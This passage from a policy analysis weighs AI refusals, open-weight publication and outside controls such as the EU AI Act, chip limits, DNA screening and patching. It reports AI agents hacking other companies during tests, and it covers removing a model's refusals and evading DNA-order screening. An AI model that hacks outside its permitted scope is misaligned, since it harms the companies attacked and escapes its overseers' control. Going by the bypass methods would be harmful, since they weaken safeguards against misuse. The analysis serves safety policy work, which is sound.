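Refusals also affect people with good reasons for asking. In Commey's baseline, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 0.70 per year, compared with 0.95 for sophisticated attackers. After a year, 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, compared with 39% of those attackers. Under these assumptions, restricting the model would delay defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

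These rates are assumptions too, but defenders might plausibly be slower. A gang can use stolen weights or buy access through a reseller, while a hospital's security team has to follow the law and its employer's rules, may not be allowed to use a Chinese model, and may have nobody who can set one up. Hugging Face's responders quickly got round the refusals they met, but they worked for a company that specialises in open models.

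A filter that can't distinguish defenders from attackers can greatly hinder defenders. Suppose 950 defenders and 50 attackers ask a model to analyse attack code, and the filter blocks 80% of each group, or 760 defenders and 40 attackers. If half of those defenders and 30 of those attackers soon find another model, the filter has left 380 defenders and 10 attackers without help. It does more good than harm only if those 10 attackers would have caused more damage than the 380 defenders would have prevented.

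Vetted access can improve the balance between stopping attackers and hindering defenders by letting defenders through. Providers could make a stronger case for their security filters if they published how often the filters block legitimate work and how long users wait for an exception. Refusals are easier to justify for the most dangerous biology than for ordinary security work, because relatively few people need detailed help with making a dangerous virus more transmissible, and society can't protect itself from a new virus as quickly as a company can fix its software.

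### When publishing a model becomes the better policy

Commey uses these rates to compare restricting access to a model with publishing its weights. The faster sophisticated attackers would find a substitute anyway, the less harm publishing adds.

In the simplest version of his calculation, H is the total harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the start. N is the net benefit of publishing, leaving those attackers aside: the help to defenders and other users, minus misuse by opportunistic people and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights. Publishing adds harm of H × ρ/(λ + ρ), where ρ is a discount rate that gives later years less weight. Publishing is the better policy when N exceeds this added harm.

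With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, and invented values of 100 for H and 40 for N, the three rates give these results:

| Attackers' rate (λ) | Harm added by publishing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 | Controlled access |
| 0.95 | 27 | Publishing |
| 4 | 8 | Publishing |

The ranking reverses at λ = ρ × (H/N − 1), which here is 0.525, or an average wait of about 1.9 years. If N is zero or negative, no rate makes publishing better. Even if every sophisticated attacker already had an equally good model, publishing another would be a mistake if it led to enough opportunistic misuse. So states' and gangs' ability to find substitutes doesn't by itself show that controls are pointless.

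Commey also ran a fuller version with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best of four policies in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. How quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes mattered less. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases when they were slowest and in 12.9% when they were fastest. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of all cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

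This comparison concerns publishing weights, which is permanent. A provider considering whether to drop one refusal from a hosted model has an easier decision, because it can keep monitoring the accounts involved and restore the refusal if things go badly.

### Whether replaceability excuses a provider

Even if refusing a request would not prevent any harm, it could still be wrong for the provider to help. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do the same thing anyway. His examples include a scientist who uses it to justify taking a job developing chemical weapons, and Britain's arms sales to South Africa under apartheid. Glover notes that the excuse would also cover a hired killer, since someone else can always be found to do that job. Most people reject it in that case, but it is hard to refute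 if an action is wrong only because of its consequences.

Glover mainly replies that people who use the excuse overlook side effects. The scientist who turns down the job could do useful research instead, which the person who takes it might not have done. A principled refusal can also influence colleagues, while accepting the job makes the work more respectable. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. He writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

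AI companies can lead one another to keep strengthening their safeguards or to keep weakening them. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms seems to have helped push OpenAI to tighten its own contract. But each company that weakens its safeguards because a rival did gives the next company the same excuse.

Glover accepts that side effects won't always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might be justified in taking weapons work. That exception doesn't fit a leading AI provider well, because competitors, customers and governments pay attention to what it does.

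Glover also considers people who each do a tiny share of a large harm. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans, and every bandit takes one bean from each bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. The same reasoning applies to a series of AI releases that each add a little risk, but it doesn't settle cases of pure substitution, where the full harm would happen even without the provider.

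Another possible reason to refuse is to avoid doing wrong oneself. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer who said that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by it but doubts that it is always the right guide, since other people may be harmed by the refusal. For example, a provider may refuse to analyse attack code to avoid any part in hacking, but a hospital under attack may suffer more damage without that analysis.

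Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* uses arms sales to oppressive governments to challenge the excuse that someone else would make the sale anyway. Showing that other sellers exist isn't enough, because they might charge more, deliver later, offer less, or have their export licences revoked. A customer who chooses a particular seller usually has a reason, so the starting assumption should be that the sale makes a difference. This applies strongly to people who hide their locations and use resold accounts to reach Claude when they could download an open model for free.

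Christensen also argues that a seller should consult the evidence before the sale. A seller who never checked whether the sale would make a difference has acted badly, even if it made none. A government that licenses unlimited sales without recording the quantity can't plausibly claim to know that the sales will be harmless. A developer that publishes weights is in a similar position, because it can't know who will use them or how much.

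Christensen's most distinctive argument is that a sale can hurt the victims even if it leaves their oppressors no better armed. The victims may reasonably see the sale as a sign that the seller doesn't care what happens to them, and each additional seller adds another insult. The argument is stronger for a publicly known surveillance contract than for a scam, because people who lose money to a scammer seldom know which AI model wrote the messages.

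If an answer is in any chemistry textbook, a provider has good reason to give it, since refusing would inconvenience students without protecting anyone. But the availability of substitutes is a poor excuse for serious harm unless the provider has good evidence that the person would have got equally useful help elsewhere, just as quickly and cheaply. Providers will rarely have that evidence without data on what people do after a refusal.

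## Controls that do not depend on the model's provider

A gang that runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server escapes every provider's safeguards, but it still needs a company to rent it the server and victims whose software has unrepaired flaws. Someone who wants to grow a virus needs DNA, whichever model gave them advice. Each of these needs creates a control point, a place in the chain from training a model to causing harm where someone can block or detect a use.

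A provider's safeguards mostly act when a user sends a request. Other controls apply earlier, when a developer buys chips or decides to publish a model, or later, when someone orders materials or attacks a target. Governments, cloud companies, DNA manufacturers and software maintainers run these controls. The later controls usually work the same way whichever model the person used, so they matter most against people who have already switched away from the provider's model.

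### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission says the rules cover anyone who places such a model on the EU market, whether or not they charge for it and wherever they are based. Z.ai therefore has duties under the Act if it makes GLM-5.3 available to people in the EU.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, and must reduce the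 risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, on documentation and on information for other companies. The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, so the Act requires the same testing for a very capable open-weight model as for a hosted one. That testing is most useful before release, when the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act recognises that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor after release. The code encourages developers of these models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on explaining the risks to people who build on the model.

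The Act barely constrains someone who removes a published model's refusals. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the uploader of an "uncensored" GLM-5.3 would have none of Z.ai's duties.

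The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or to the source code. *Article 93* allows it to ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

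Europeans can lose access to a hosted model the same day it is withdrawn. Recalling an open-weight model can't remove the copies people already have, though it would slow new downloads and might lead law-abiding companies to stop using the model.

### The Act's military and research exclusions

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The Act therefore does not cover a model that a European defence ministry runs on its classified network for those purposes alone. The company that supplied the model may still have duties under the Act for the version it sells to other customers.

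The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission's first big enforcement case may depend on this exclusion. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported in October that the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and that some argue the research exclusion protects this kind of test. Formal investigations into the agents' hacking of Hugging Face and three other firms could open as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

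The exclusion fits some of the models in the Hugging Face break-in better than others. The main one was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so all the work on it came before any sale. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but customers were already using it, so it is harder to argue that a test of Sol took place before it went on the market. The Commission could also argue that a developer's duty to reduce a model's systemic risks continues for as long as the developer works with the model. If the Commission loses both arguments, the EU's main AI law will not cover some of the most dangerous things that AI companies do with their own models.

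### China's rules for public services

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China. According to Commey, the companies that run these services have duties on content, data, privacy, labelling and incident handling. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not cover research or internal use.

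These rules apply to Moonshot when someone in Shanghai uses its Kimi app, but not to someone in Texas who has downloaded Kimi K3. Commey points out that the rules give China no power to recall copies held abroad. The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing its next model, but so far it has encouraged publication.

The rules also differ in purpose from most American companies' safeguards. They target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to Stanford's Graham Webster, as reported by The Next Web. Özcan and colleagues similarly found that the rules put less emphasis on problems specific to advanced AI, such as testing models for unexpected behaviour. A Chinese chat app could therefore comply with the rules on political speech and still give a hacker useful help.

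### The American framework for testing models

The US federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government early access for up to 30 days. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, notes in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* that the order prohibits a mandatory licence or approval before release.

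Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the administration had settled the details of its voluntary framework for testing AI models by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so most of what outsiders know about its scope comes from leaks.

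Three people familiar with the White House's plan to vet AI models told POLITICO that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Citing American media, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports that the framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability, which probably include those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). The companies and the White House may disagree about what counts as state of the art, and the government might review open-weight models later if their abilities improve sharply.

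There is a case for the exemption. The best American open-weight models are about six months behind the best hosted ones, so the government can learn early what open models will soon be able to do by testing hosted models. Reviews also take time and staff, which a small developer may not have. But the developer of an open-weight model can't add a filter after release, so a review before release would do more good for an open-weight model close to a dangerous threshold than for a hosted one. GLM-5.3 would fall outside the framework either way, because its developer is Chinese.

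One part of the order applies whichever model someone uses. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, note that it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Such break-ins were already crimes. A prosecutor can charge a gang that used GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's cooperation, but must identify the gang's members and find them in a country that will arrest them.

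### The proposal to bar Chinese models from federal work

American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models quickly, and two committees of the House of Representatives spent seven months investigating why. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees also examined whether American open-weight models are good enough to give companies a real choice. The chairs concluded that the American models aren't good enough at the prices companies want to pay.

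The best evidence in the report comes from three companies, whose answers IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises.

| Company | Use of Chinese models | What the committees learned |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the US | They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls |
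| DoorDash | 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run | Replacing one could take six months; the company could switch most of the others almost immediately |
| Anysphere, maker of the Cursor coding tool | Its flagship Composer 2 model builds on one from Moonshot | The public found out only when an outside developer identified the model underneath |

The committees chose these companies, so their answers don't show what share of American business uses Chinese models. Sales figures would not include Airbnb or DoorDash, which had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The Anysphere case shows that even a product's customers may not know which model they are using.

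*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report that makes 12 recommendations, none of which is law. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Another would create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. Others call for systematic testing of Chinese models and for an American open-weight programme.

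The main worry behind the bar is dependence. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairs argue that models are harder to trace because people can download, adapt and rename them, and build them into other products. They also warn that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

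A company that already has the weights could keep using them after such a change, and running them on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customers' data goes to China. Unlike Huawei's equipment, the model does not need its maker's support, which weakens the comparison. The comparison fits better for hidden flaws in a model's behaviour, which a buyer might not find by testing.

The bar would do very little to control misuse, because only federal contractors would have to follow it. The foreword describes attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. People worry most about this kind of use when they worry about open weights, though the attacker may have used DeepSeek's hosted service instead of a private copy. An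 American procurement rule would not have affected the attacks in either case.

The ban could also leave some defenders worse off. Hugging Face's responders turned to a Chinese model when American ones refused their requests. A federal contractor in the same position would need an American open model, which would probably be less capable. The chairs' proposed American programme would ease that problem, but criminals could also download any strong model it released with public weights.

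### Limits on chips

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a model near the frontier. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China, which can slow the training of future models. According to Commey's summary of the rules, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop planned worldwide limits on chips. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for sales of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to eligible buyers in China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Guidance in May 2026 kept an existing rule that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world.

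Chip limits have not kept China from producing models that are useful to hackers. Z.ai is on the Entity List, a US government list of organisations to which American companies generally can't export without a licence. It still trained GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws less than five months after Anthropic announced that model. The limits may still have slowed Z.ai by leaving it with fewer chips. Chinese developers can make the limits less effective by training their models on American models' answers and by renting computing power in other countries.

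Export limits on chips may affect future models, but, as Commey writes, they "cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights that are already trained". The rules are designed for data centres with thousands of chips, so they also won't stop a gang from renting the single server needed to run a compressed GLM-5.3.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

A cloud company could check who is renting its machines, much as a bank checks who is opening an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was meant to catch people who get around the limits on chip exports by renting, and hackers who run attacks from American servers.

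A rule of this kind works better for detecting the training of frontier models than for detecting misuse. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, which no cloud company could overlook. The House report says that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 takes only a few thousand dollars of computing. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $3,000 buys about five days on a machine with eight chips. Thousands of ordinary businesses rent that much, and someone who downloads a version with the refusals already removed doesn't need to rent even that amount.

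Checking the identities of people who rent servers could help investigators after an attack. If they trace it to a rented server, a verified name gives them somewhere to start. A gang that knows this has to find a stolen identity or a less careful company, which takes time and money. A cloud company could also scan what its customers' machines are doing, but hospitals and law firms rent private servers so that nobody else reads their data. Checks by American companies don't cover servers elsewhere or machines that people own, and closing a customer's account doesn't delete a copy of the model saved on another machine.

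### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The trial by Hong and colleagues modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Anyone who follows that route needs physical DNA, and most people have to buy it from a manufacturer that builds it from the sequence they send. A careful manufacturer compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, it checks whether the customer has a good reason to want the DNA before shipping it.

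This control has a big advantage over a chatbot filter because the manufacturer doesn't have to guess a customer's intentions from a conversation, and the check works whether the customer got help from Claude, a downloaded model without safeguards or a textbook. It can also cause less trouble for legitimate scientists, because a university laboratory can usually prove what it does.

The rules on screening DNA orders have large gaps. Many of the biggest manufacturers screen voluntarily as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity. Other manufacturers may screen less thoroughly or not at all. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it didn't cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials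 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. At the end of 2025 no American law required every manufacturer to screen its orders. Britain had voluntary guidance, and the European Commission had just proposed mandatory checks as part of its Biotech Act.

Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how well screening worked. With the FBI's approval, they ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 manufacturers, using simple tricks to disguise the pieces. They reported in 2024 that 36 of the 38 had sent the pieces. Splitting a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces works partly because manufacturers don't routinely share information about customers who order from several of them. Buyers can also avoid manufacturers' screening by making DNA on a benchtop machine in their own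 laboratory, unless the machine does its own screening.

AI has opened another gap in screening. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to change the sequences of 72 dangerous proteins in ways that might preserve their function. Some screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After the makers updated their software, the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Wittmann's team didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The result is still fairly encouraging because a software update closed most of the gap, whereas a provider can't update copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

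Screening cannot stop someone from growing a pathogen from an infected animal or extracting a poison from a plant. It is also a weak barrier to a state laboratory, which may have its own machines or look like a legitimate customer. It is most useful against people like the novice in the first test case, who lack both equipment and a credible reason for the order. A chatbot's refusal also matters most for these people, so the two controls give two chances to stop the same person. To use invented numbers, if a refusal stopped 80% of such people and screening independently stopped 70% of the rest, 6% would get past both. In reality, people who get past one barrier are probably better than average at getting past the next.

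### Repairing software before attackers catch up

Once a software flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it, whether they use a downloaded model, any other model, or none. AI can speed up repair by finding flaws, but the same ability helps attackers, so it matters whether defenders or attackers get a strong model first.

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders can use a model and the public can't. Anthropic created one in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Defenders have to finish their work before the window closes and, as with vetted access, before attackers get a comparable model.

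The earlier example of Z.ai's two-week delay used Commey's formula for the chance of this. As before, μ is the defenders' yearly rate and λ the attackers', while τ is the length of the window in years. The chance that the defenders finish at around time t is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that the attackers still have nothing by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from the start of the window to its end gives:

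P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the earlier formula for a race with no time limit. The second part reduces it because the window closes.

In Commey's example of slow defenders and fast attackers, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers take three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year (τ = 1). The chance of having protection in place in time is 0.5/4.5 (about 0.111) multiplied by 1 − e^(−4.5) (about 0.989), or about 11%. The other rows in this table change one or more of these numbers, and the last two use Commey's baseline rates.

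| Defenders' rate (μ) | Attackers' rate (λ) | Window (τ) | Chance of protection in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 years | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 year | 18% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 year | 20% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 30 days | 18% |

In the first case, a ten-year window does no better than a one-year window, because the attackers have nearly always found a substitute long before the first year ends. Doubling the defenders' speed nearly doubles their chance. Halving the attackers' speed, which is roughly what a very successful chip policy might do, helps almost as much. The final row uses a 30-day window, the most early access that the American framework allows. Even quick defenders would usually need longer.

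In Commey's fuller comparison of four policies, a defender-first window came out best at the baseline values, just ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. It was best in 31.3% of his 2,048 combinations of assumptions, though it nearly tied with another policy in many of them. His analysis also omits the possibility that one of the selected defenders leaks the AI model. A leak becomes more likely as the group grows, but a small group excludes most of the organisations that need protection.

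### What happened under Project Glasswing

Figures from Project Glasswing suggest that flaws were found faster than they were fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the 5,083 flaws therefore had a recorded fix. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available to anyone for more than two months.

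That 4% measures something different from the 11% in Commey's example, which is the chance of finishing before attackers have a substitute. The 4% is the share of flaws fixed by a certain date, including some that maintainers may have fixed after GLM-5.3 came out. Many of the reports may have been recent. If the average flaw had been with its maintainers for three months, which is a guess, a 4% share would imply a rate of about μ = 0.17 a year, or nearly six years per fix on average. The true rate is probably higher, because maintainers tend to fix the most dangerous flaws first and may repair some without anyone updating the ledger. But it would have to be many times higher for most fixes to arrive before a substitute that took five months.

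Attackers may not know about an unfixed flaw, because they have to find it themselves and Anthropic has a reason to keep the details private until there is a fix. But a model that approaches Mythos Preview's ability could find many of the same flaws, and a published fix can help attackers, as Ament and colleagues found with Firefox. A flaw remains useful to attackers until the people running the software install the fix.

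Most of the delay comes from human work. A maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a repair, and check that it doesn't break anything else. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software in their spare time, and a programme that sends them thousands of reports adds to their workload without giving them more time. Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches and the number of systems protected, rather than to dates. Funding maintainers would probably help more than lengthening the defender-first period.

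The American government has started to organise some of this work. The June executive order called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and on 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, which receives reports of flaws found with AI, verifies them, ranks them by importance and passes them to the government and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Commey, the White House said Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking reports but gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws. Ranking could help when there are far more reports than people to deal with them, but it won't help a small firm that never installs updates, the kind the criminal group in the second test case is looking for.

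### The control points and the three test cases

None of these controls replaces a provider's safeguards across all three test cases. DNA screening is the best extra protection against the novice, and software repair is the best against the criminal group. Almost none of the controls apply to the defence ministry except the laws that govern its own conduct. The table assumes that the novice uses a hosted chat app, the criminal group runs its own copy of an open-weight model, and the ministry uses a model on a classified network.

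| Control point | Novice growing a virus | Criminal group hacking small firms | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makes the provider test the model and reduce its risks | Can require testing before release, but can't retrieve copies | Excludes purely military uses |
| China's 2023 rules | Cover public services in China, with a focus on political content | No hold on copies abroad | Don't apply, since the system isn't a public service |
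| US voluntary framework | Tests hacking ability, so adds little | Reportedly leaves out open-weight models | Gives the US government early access but doesn't limit its uses |
| Proposed US bar on Chinese models | No effect | No effect | Would limit which models US contractors can use |
| Criminal law | Applies if police learn of the plan | Applies, if police can identify and arrest the group | Rarely applies to authorised operations |
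| Chip limits | May delay a stronger open model | May delay the next model, but not the one it has | Can slow a rival state's training |
| Cloud customer checks | No effect on a chat app | Can identify who rented a server, usually after the attack | No effect on the ministry's own machines |
| DNA screening | Can stop the order if the manufacturer screens well | No effect | Little effect on a state laboratory |
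| Software repair | No effect | Stops attacks on repaired flaws, once firms install the update | Also protects the ministry's hacking targets |
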